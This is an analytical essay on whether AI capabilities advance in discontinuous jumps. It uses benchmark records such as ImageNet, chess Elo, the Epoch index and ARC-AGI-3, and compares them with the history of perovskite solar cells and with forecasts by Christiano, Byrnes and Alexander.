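A gain of five percentage points in efficiency adds the same amount of power whether a solar cell starts at 5 percent or at 20. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no measure this simple. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and five more points can be trivial on one benchmark and a major advance on another. So whether a new method appears to cause a jump depends on the choice of measure even more in AI than in solar cells.

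### Lines and frontiers in AI

In AI, each method has its own technology line. Image recognition programs, for example, once relied on visual features their designers chose, such as edges and textures. Neural networks, which form a separate line, use examples to learn which features matter. The frontier is the best score of any system on a measure broad enough to cover many abilities.

A single benchmark makes a poor frontier because it has a floor and a ceiling. A weak system gets almost everything wrong, and once a system gets almost everything right, further progress no longer shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

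expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the system's general ability, *b* is the ability at which a system would score 50 percent, and *a* measures how steep the curve is.

Suppose a is 0.5 and ability rises steadily by 12 points a year. In the year when ability goes from 6 points below b to 6 points above it, the score rises from 5 to 95 percent. In the year before and the year after, the score rises by less than 5 percentage points each. A chart of this benchmark would show a sudden leap, although ability improved at the same rate in all three years.

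Solar cells have a ceiling too, but theirs comes from physics. A benchmark's ceiling only means that its authors included no harder questions.

### Image recognition and chess

Neural networks took the lead in image recognition in 2012. ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, came out in 2009, and a yearly contest using it began in 2010. Programs had to name the object in each photograph and were allowed five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the lowest error in the first contest as 28.2 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images in 2012, and that no other team got below 25 percent in the first three contests. The other values in the table are the contest's published winning results.

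| Year | Winning error (%) | Reduction from the year before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 9 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 36 |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 29 |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 43 |
| 2015 | 3.6 | 46 |

The error fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests and by 9.4 points in the third. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. The lead is about four years on a logarithmic scale and nearly six using the inverse of the error. AI Impacts tried all three scales and found no jump of more than ten years on any of them. But all these estimates are weakly supported, because the earlier trend consists of only one yearly gain.

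AlexNet was also the first of several big steps. Neural networks won the next three contests, and each winner cut the remaining error by 29 to 46 percent. By 2015 the error was below the 5.1 percent that AI Impacts gives for the better of two human annotators. Grace similarly treats the Pyramid of Djoser, which was more than four times as tall as anything before it, as the start of a faster trend. In that trend, five successive pyramids raised the record from 13 to 146.5 metres in about a century.

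The neural network line was much older than its first win. AI Impacts traces it back to LeNet, a network from 1998, and an earlier image contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005. But the line appears in the ImageNet record only once it is already ahead. Its earlier progress was on smaller tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, and large networks probably couldn't outperform other methods until somebody had collected enough labelled photographs. That would make this a threshold entry, like the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

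Computer chess has a longer and smoother record. Chess programs have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. AI Impacts followed the best program on a Swedish ranking list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. The rise was regular except for a jump of about four years' progress in 2008. The series ends before most leading programs adopted neural networks, so it mainly records steady work on one method, searching through possible moves.

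### How the Epoch index works

Both of those records cover a single skill. The most useful series for general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it combines nearly 40 benchmarks using a statistical model similar to those examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. The model simultaneously estimates each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. A system rates higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable systems do badly on it.

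The index can therefore compare an old system with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other systems' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. It also has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks when systems approach the maximum score on the existing ones.

The scale's unit is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. All the systems in the index are language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text.

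### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, whereas earlier language models usually started on the answer straight away. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer.

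The table gives some of the record scores, from data that Epoch AI retrieved on 1 September 2026. The last value comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Date | Model | Reasoning model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | No | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Yes | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 |
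| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 167 |

From March 2023 to June 2024, the record rose by 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3.0 points a year. Then o1-mini added 6.6 points in 12 weeks. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 2.2 years, so the jump put the record about 2.0 years ahead of the earlier trend. If we use o1-preview, which scored 135.8, instead of o1-mini, the jump is 1.7 years.

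As with silicon, the answer depends on where the earlier trend starts. Almost all of the gain before June 2024 came after February of that year, so a trend that starts in February is nearly four times as steep as one that starts earlier.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Jump at o1-mini (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Record, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Epoch's fit to models without reasoning, 2023 to 2025 | 6 | 0.9 |
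| Epoch's fit to the record, late 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Record, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.35 |

None of these is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval is 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4. If GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval, the record was rising by more than 7 points a year before June 2024, and the largest jump in the table shrinks from 2.0 years to 0.7.

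Unlike perovskites, reasoning models were ahead of every rival on the day they appeared. This is partly because developers make them by further training an existing language model, so they start with most of its ability, much as a tandem cell starts with most of the efficiency of its silicon. OpenAI also did the early work in private, so the public record doesn't include any weaker reasoning models it may have had before September 2024.

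### A faster trend, and when it began

The rate of progress changed more than the level did. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, in a nearly straight line. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year. At the old rate of 3.0 points a year, the gain since June 2024 would have taken more than 12 years, so by September 2026 the frontier was about ten years ahead of the old trend. No single model had added more than about two years to that lead.

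The trend has also passed a small test. Epoch's line, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for early September, with a 90 percent interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 167.

The start date of the faster trend is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the record from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is entirely before o1-preview. The speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The slope before the bend is higher than 3.0 because the analysis includes models from before 2023, for which estimates are highly uncertain, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI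 capabilities accelerated*.

Reasoning models may have started the acceleration even though the April date precedes them. Epoch required the two lines to meet at the bend, so the fit could not show a sudden jump. If the level did jump in September, the fit would compensate by moving the bend to an earlier date. The size of this effect can be estimated from Epoch's newer analysis, which fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher and rising 8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line around February 2024, when no reasoning model was on the market.

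However, some evidence suggests an earlier start. Models without reasoning gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. These models were therefore already improving quickly before o1 came out, and they continued to do so afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. It used four measures:

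- the Epoch index
- a combined index of mathematics benchmarks
- the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time
- WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems

On the first three, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several curves that bend upwards smoothly did almost as well, so the data don't rule out a gradual acceleration. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a model with a single break.

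WeirdML showed no acceleration. Systems get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks without a clear right answer may not have accelerated as much.

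"Reasoning models" is also a loose name for what changed. Within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and using more computing power for each answer. The index can't separate the effects of these three changes.

A more basic problem with all such numbers is that the index's scale may be uneven. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The distance between two scores depends on the statistical model, so a different model could stretch one part of the scale and change both the slopes and the jumps. Expressing a jump in years removes the arbitrary unit but doesn't correct for uneven spacing. Only a very uneven scale could hide a slope that at least doubled, but the difference between a jump of 0.35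 years and one of 0.9 years means little.

The faster trend might also be temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Popst argues that companies are scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points. If so, this is a kind of catch-up growth that would slow once the methods had grown large. The explanation is plausible, but there was no sign of a slowdown by September 2026, two years after o1-preview.

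### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on one benchmark rose far faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games by playing them, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI score at release was 0.5 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

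It is hard to say how many years ahead of the trend these results were. The July score has no earlier trend to compare it with, because the benchmark was only four months old. If these three scores are the whole record, the top score rose by about 7 points a month until July and then by 32.5 points in six weeks, which puts Astra about three months ahead. When scores on a benchmark rise from near zero to more than half the maximum in half a year, even a huge step can't be many years ahead of the trend.

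The broader measures show no similar jump. Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 score about sixtyfold, but its Epoch index score of 161.6 was slightly below the existing record of 162.5. Astra's score on that index was close to the trend. On another broad measure, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 53, 6 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since taken the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its index, so the scores of 53 and 65 may not be strictly comparable.

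The S-shaped curve can account for most of the contrast. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the Epoch index and Astra scored 167. A curve through both models' ARC-AGI-3 results has a steepness of about 0.48, close to that of the invented example above. If the index rises 14 points a year, scores on a benchmark that steep would go from 5 to 95 percent in ten and a half months. The curve predicts 11 percent for Claude Opus 5, which actually scored 30.2 percent. However, Epoch's interval for that model extends about three index points either way, and at the upper end the curve would predict 35 percent.

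A new model's gains can also vary widely between benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of only about 7 points. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 was much larger, so whether progress looks steady or sudden depends on which benchmark one follows.

Even the ARC-AGI-3 score has two versions. Astra scored 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on the same day, and OpenAI advertises the higher figure. The two tests used different harnesses, the software that presents the games to the model and manages what it remembers. The higher score relied on memory features that OpenAI had designed. The lower one came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats it as the fair comparison. Changing the harness changed the score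 by 37 points, more than the record had gained since July.

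## Does the perovskite pattern apply to new AI methods?

Perovskite cells needed about nine years to pass the best CIGS cells, and anyone who looked at the chart could see them approaching. The first reasoning models led every rival on the day OpenAI released them. People will have years of warning if the next important AI method improves as gradually as perovskites did, but they may have none if it arrives the way reasoning models did.

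### An argument in four steps

The case for expecting the slower pattern rests on four premises:

1. A new method starts out worse than the leading one.
2. People see and measure its weak early versions.
3. It catches up slowly enough for people to notice.
4. Its growth slows as it nears the frontier.

If all four premises hold, a new method changes the slope of the frontier but doesn't make it jump. This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody in the debate lists the premises this way. The closest statement comes from Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. In a 2021 discussion of how suddenly AI might advance, he wrote that some ways of doing things improve faster than others, "but usually they start off worse". They later overtake the slower methods, and progress is then faster for at least a while. His example was the car. He hadn't studied its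 history closely, but he expected that there were many bad cars long before good ones replaced horses.

Christiano allowed for exceptions, though he thought they were rare. If a method needs an enormous fixed investment before it works at all, nobody can build a small, poor version first, so it may be far better than its rivals when it first appears.

One critic replied that switching from a slow method to a fast one is itself a discontinuity. This disagreement is partly about words, because the critic meant a discontinuity in the rate of progress, which is a change of slope that Christiano also expected. They did disagree about how abrupt the change would be, which depends on the premises.

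### Where new technologies start

We can test Christiano's claim about what "usually" happens with data from *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010). Sood and Tellis traced every basic technology ever sold in seven markets: electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. For each market they chose one main measure of performance, such as storage capacity for computer memory. They checked whether each new technology was better or worse than the leading one when it first went on sale.

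The sample has 36 technologies, and the reported percentages imply that 17 started below the leader and 19 above it. The count seems to include the first technology in each of the seven markets, such as the incandescent bulb, which had no earlier rival in the sample. Without those seven, between 10 and 16 of the remaining 29 started below the leader, which is between a third and just over half. Neither count supports the claim that new technologies usually start below the leader.

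However, Sood and Tellis date each technology from its first commercial product, even if laboratories had known the principle for decades. By that rule, the 3.8 percent cell of 2009 wouldn't count. Perovskites would enter the sample in 2024, with Oxford PV's tandem panels, after researchers had already made most of the improvements. The sample therefore can't refute the claim that new technologies start out worse in the laboratory, but it does show that a technology is often already ahead when buyers first meet it. Public measures of AI have the same limitation, because they mostly begin with released models.

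The answer also depends on what counts as a new technology. Sood and Tellis count a technology as new only if it uses a new scientific principle. They treat the change from carbide to tungsten filaments as an improvement within one technology. Perovskite and silicon cells work by the same physical effect, so under this definition they might not count as separate technologies.

AI methods are just as hard to separate. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander arranges them as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) from 2017, and models that reason step by step from 2024. A successor could branch off at any of these. If it keeps the transformer, it can start with most of the ability of existing models. If it shares only the idea of a neural network, its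 developers will have to rebuild much more, so the first premise is more likely to hold.

### Who sees the weak versions

Solar researchers have good reason to publish a mediocre cell. The chart has a separate line for each type of cell, so a group can set a record while still far behind silicon. An AI company gains little from releasing a model that is worse than its competitors' models, and it may lose its lead if it explains a promising idea.

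Many of the people looking for new methods now work in small private laboratories, often called neolabs. *The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded in two years, which together had raised $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Just over half had published any code, and fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. The best funded include Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded in June 2024. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* quotes him as saying on a podcast in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them.

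This is only partial evidence of secrecy, because a laboratory can publish papers or test scores without code, and a laboratory that is a few months old may have nothing to publish yet.

Secrecy also has to last a long time to produce a large jump. Suppose a new method passes the leader in private and its developers keep it hidden for h more years. If it improves r times as fast as the leader, then on its release

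jump in years = (r − 1) × h

A method that improves three times as fast as the old trend and stays hidden for half a year would appear one year ahead of it. To appear ten years ahead, it would have to stay hidden for five years, and a company with investors to satisfy and employees who change jobs would struggle to keep it secret that long.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, sees a different problem with the second premise. In 2025 he argued that the most important work on new methods comes from researchers who experiment with toy models and share their papers and code openly. The early versions would then be public, but few people would realise what they were.

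Even a very poor solar cell has an efficiency that can be compared with the record, but a small AI program that learns to find its way through a maze has no score on an index made of mathematics and programming questions. So nobody can say how far behind the leader it is, or how fast it is catching up. Neural networks were in a similar position when they could read handwritten digits but had not yet entered the ImageNet contest.

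### Neglected methods and sudden money

One of Christiano's critics used the first premise to argue against him. Few people invest in a method while it is worse than the leading one, so a lot of easy progress remains undone. Once the method looks promising, money and researchers arrive together. A poor start could therefore make the later rise more abrupt.

Perovskites are a good test of this because researchers rushed in once solid cells appeared in 2012. Even so, perovskites took more than three and a half years from the first long-lasting solid cell to match cadmium telluride, and about six to pass CIGS. The rush made the record efficiency rise very steeply, but it still passed through all the values in between.

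Other technologies have improved less regularly. Sood and Tellis found that most of those in their sample improved in spurts separated by long periods without progress. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after a large improvement almost 20 years later. In such a case, the average speed of catching up is a poor predictor of how much warning people will get. About 45 percent of the technologies never overtook the leader.

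New AI methods are also less neglected than early perovskites were. DT Next's *Meta's former AI chief's startup valued at $3.5 bn* describes AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded because he thinks language models can't lead to truly intelligent machines. It was a month old and had 12 employees when investors gave it more than $1 billion. Another neolab, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in January 2026 and later $1 billion. It wants to train models with less data and computing power, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. This funding should help researchers develop new methods sooner, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to be made in a sudden rush later.

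Software can improve faster than materials because a better procedure may work immediately on existing computers. A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested sorting as an example. To sort a million items, insertion sort, a simple method, makes about 250 billion comparisons on average. Merge sort needs about 20 million, roughly 12,500 times fewer.

Christiano doubted that such cases were common. In the areas he knew, researchers usually found a fairly good procedure early and then improved it slowly. He guessed that big jumps account for about a tenth of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, on problems people care about. In sorting, both methods apparently date from 1945, so the slow one was not the best available for long. The participant later conceded that performance usually changes more gradually than ideas do, because turning an idea into a result takes money and work.

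### Computing power that already exists

Alexander thinks the next method will need less time for this work. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, its first commercial success, and he thinks most of that time went into scaling up. The leading AI companies have since built the necessary computing power. If somebody invents a better method in 2030, a company willing to bet on it could quickly use it to train models the size of a human brain.

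Suppose a new method needs a thousand times the computing power of its first demonstration to match the leading model. If its developers can increase their computing power tenfold each year, they need three years, and other people can follow each stage. A company that already has the computers could take the same three steps in two-month training runs and finish in half a year. It could also skip the middle steps, and then the public would see nothing between the demonstration and a model as good as the leading one.

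Ready-made equipment still doesn't remove every delay. Perovskite researchers inherited much of their first design from dye-sensitised cells and needed years to perfect it. An AI company would also have to find out whether a method that works in a small model works in a large one. It would probably run medium-sized tests before committing its largest data centres, though it might not publish the results.

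Alexander doesn't predict a jump. He expects companies to keep using language models as long as more computing power makes them better. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives, after which progress would resume where language models left off, "going at the same rate". This would be even smoother than the perovskite pattern, since the rate of progress wouldn't change either.

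He gives little support for the equal rate, and reasoning models fit his account badly. Companies adopted them while models without reasoning were still improving quickly. The frontier has risen faster since then, although the acceleration may have begun earlier.

In Astral Codex Ten, he also estimates how long the wait for a new method might be, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one common version, the chance that nothing replaces a method of age T within the next t years is

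T ÷ (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50 percent chance of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. The rule uses only the method's age, so these figures are very rough. But they show that even if AI needs a new method, the wait is not necessarily long.

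### A small team with a much better method

Byrnes expects the third premise to fail completely. He describes the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, as about 100 million similar units that together form one general learning system. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and people later used it, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. From this he infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, that nobody has found it yet, and that language models don't contain it.

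He guesses that this method could train an AI system to human level on about one gaming graphics card. Once it produced anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. That might take up to two years. At the extreme, a single training run could produce the first impressive results and reach superintelligence within a week.

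Perovskites needed far more work than the 30 person-years Byrnes allows. Researchers had published very roughly 2,000 papers on them by the end of 2015, just before the record reached 22.1 percent. At one person-year per paper, that is about 70 times his figure. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because his figure excludes the work before the first impressive result, which he expects to be the hardest part.

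Byrnes's reason is that language models learn by imitating human text, so they become useful early. A method without this shortcut would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would attract little attention until it could do things that language models can't. By then, he thinks, it would have solved nearly every problem that could have stopped it, so it would pass human level with little further work. But AlphaZero played games with exact rules and a clear result at the end of each one. Running a company or developing a medicine gives slower and less certain feedback.

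Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with very large potential profits. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Far more people are trying to improve AI than were trying to improve suitcases, but he replies that a simple idea can still be very hard to find, as many short mathematical proofs have been.

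Some readers of his essay doubted that the brain's method is simple. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match its performance but don't clearly exceed it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that these designs may share a weakness because they all belong to the same general approach. If so, their similar results are weak evidence about a method outside it.

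A stronger objection is that people would get useful but flawed versions of the new method before the complete one. Computers can run quickly and copy programs, and developers could use both advantages to compensate for a part that is still missing. Byrnes replies that something specific would have to hold those versions back for years, and he can't see what it would be.

This reply seems too quick, given the history of perovskites. After researchers removed the liquid, they faced uneven films, then surface defects, and then the short lifetime of panels. Very few people could have named these later obstacles in 2009, and each took years to reduce. A new AI method may have a similar series of problems that nobody can identify yet, so failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that there isn't one.

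### Limits and feedback

The frontier can stay free of jumps even if the fourth premise is false. A line that rises in small, public steps can't pass the leader by more than one step, however steep it is. But steeper lines tend to have larger steps. Perovskites were gaining roughly half a point a year when they overtook CIGS. Suppose they had still been gaining 4.9 points a year, as at their fastest, with one new record a year. A single record could then have taken them from just below CIGS to almost 4.9 points above it, about 15 years of progress at the frontier's earlier rate.

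Perovskite efficiency gains had slowed by then mainly because the cells were approaching a physical limit. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for AI. The brain is proof that human-level ability is possible, and Byrnes lists several ways for machines to exceed it, including more neurons, higher speed and copies that share what they learn. He does think language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge, because they learn by imitation. One reader objected that reinforcement learning might get them past that limit on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

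A new method might still improve more slowly near the frontier, because its developers could no longer borrow data, equipment and training techniques from the leader. This would probably slow it less than a physical limit would.

AI also differs from solar cells because its products can help with the research. A more efficient solar cell doesn't help anyone design the next one, whereas an AI system can write the software for the next experiment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula for such cases in 2014:

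speed of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

By this formula, each point of efficiency became more than four times as difficult for perovskite researchers after March 2016, when progress slowed even though more people were working on it. Solar research could offset this only by recruiting more people and giving them better tools. In AI, better systems can add to the research effort, so progress could speed up even as the problems become harder.

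The strength of this feedback depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI makes a share f of research s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work at that speed, research becomes 5.3 times as fast. The effect could therefore stay modest for a long time and then grow quickly as AI takes over the last tasks.

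Individual reports from programmers suggest a large s for some tasks. In February 2026, a software engineer interviewing Byrnes said an AI coding agent had finished in thirty minutes what would have taken him a weekend. That is one person's impression of one kind of work, and programming is only part of AI research.

The overall record shows no strong feedback so far. Strong feedback should have bent the Epoch index upwards, but the index has followed a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models. AI could still be contributing to this progress. According to Alexander, the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science. If progress stayed nearly steady despite this, the problems were probably getting harder, and help from AI may have partly offset the added difficulty.

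Feedback alone would steepen the curve gradually, so it would not create a jump in the strict sense. But if progress became several times as fast, successive models a few months apart could differ as much as models years apart do now.

### Methods built on the leader

The four premises fit a rival that has to start far behind the leader. They fit much less well when developers add a new method to the current leader, as they did when they put perovskite on silicon and applied reinforcement learning to existing language models. The combination can keep most of the leader's performance, so the first premise may be false from the outset.

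The size of the first step depends on how much the new technology adds and how much the leading one loses when the two are combined. In a record tandem cell, the silicon layer contributes about 15 percentage points less efficiency than it would alone, and the perovskite adds about 22.

Reinforcement learning probably has a smaller loss to make up, because the language model keeps most of its knowledge and developers can return to an earlier version if training makes it worse. Solar researchers published early tandems that were less efficient than silicon, but AI developers have no reason to release a combination that performs worse than the original model. The first public version is therefore likely to be ahead already. The first reasoning models were ahead by up to about two years, on the least favourable choice of trend.

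Tandem cells also change the slope of the record sooner than perovskite cells alone. Once a tandem is ahead, every improvement in its perovskite layer raises the record for silicon-based cells, whereas perovskites on their own made their fastest gains far below the frontier. Improvements in a new training method that is still far from its own limit could likewise raise the frontier for language models, so the tandem is probably a better guide to AI than the perovskite cell alone.

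One reader of Byrnes's essay expected the most capable future systems to be language models with extra parts, which would violate the first premise. Byrnes expects them to use a method that trains from scratch, which would satisfy the first premise but violate the third.

### How far one case should move a forecast

A simple calculation shows how much one example should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that 10 percent or 30 percent of important new methods cause a jump, so she puts the chance for the next method at 20 percent. She then picks one past technology at random and finds no jump. The chance of this was 90 percent if the lower rate is right and 70 percent if the higher rate is, so her forecast falls to just under 19 percent. If she had found a jump, it would have risen to 25 percent.

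But people cite perovskites because their line on the chart is so steep and easy to follow, so they aren't a random example. Someone who searches ten technologies for one without a jump is almost certain to find it on either view, so finding one shouldn't move the forecast from 20 percent. The same applies to nuclear weapons and YBCO, which people cite because they did jump. A broad survey is better evidence of how common jumps are, though even the AI Impacts survey favoured trends that looked abrupt.

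One of Christiano's critics added that rare jumps can still matter most. Someone who invested in horses in the late 1800s could have said, correctly, that new technologies seldom leap past the competition, and the car would still have ruined the investment.

Perovskites are more useful for working out what to check in AI. If a neolab published a new kind of model that scored well below the leaders, and its successors took a year or more to catch up, that would support the four-premise argument. After releasing a model, companies could also disclose when they built the first weak version of its method and how well that version scored. This would show whether an apparent jump was actually gradual progress inside the company.

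A jump on a single benchmark would be weak evidence against the argument. The evidence would be much stronger if a model using a new method led several broad measures when it first appeared. On the Epoch index, a model one year ahead of the trend would score about 14 points above it, which is more than the whole gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra. A model ten years ahead, the AI Impacts threshold for a substantial jump, would score about 140 points above the trend, or seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI could therefore change very suddenly by most people's standards without meeting that threshold.

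Steady progress in language models is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects it to continue until the new method appears. He admitted in February 2026 that the models had become more capable than he would have guessed. The evidence against him would be stronger if a language model founded a company and grew it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which he thinks such models will never do. It would strongly support his view if a small team matched the leading models with a thousandth of their computing power.
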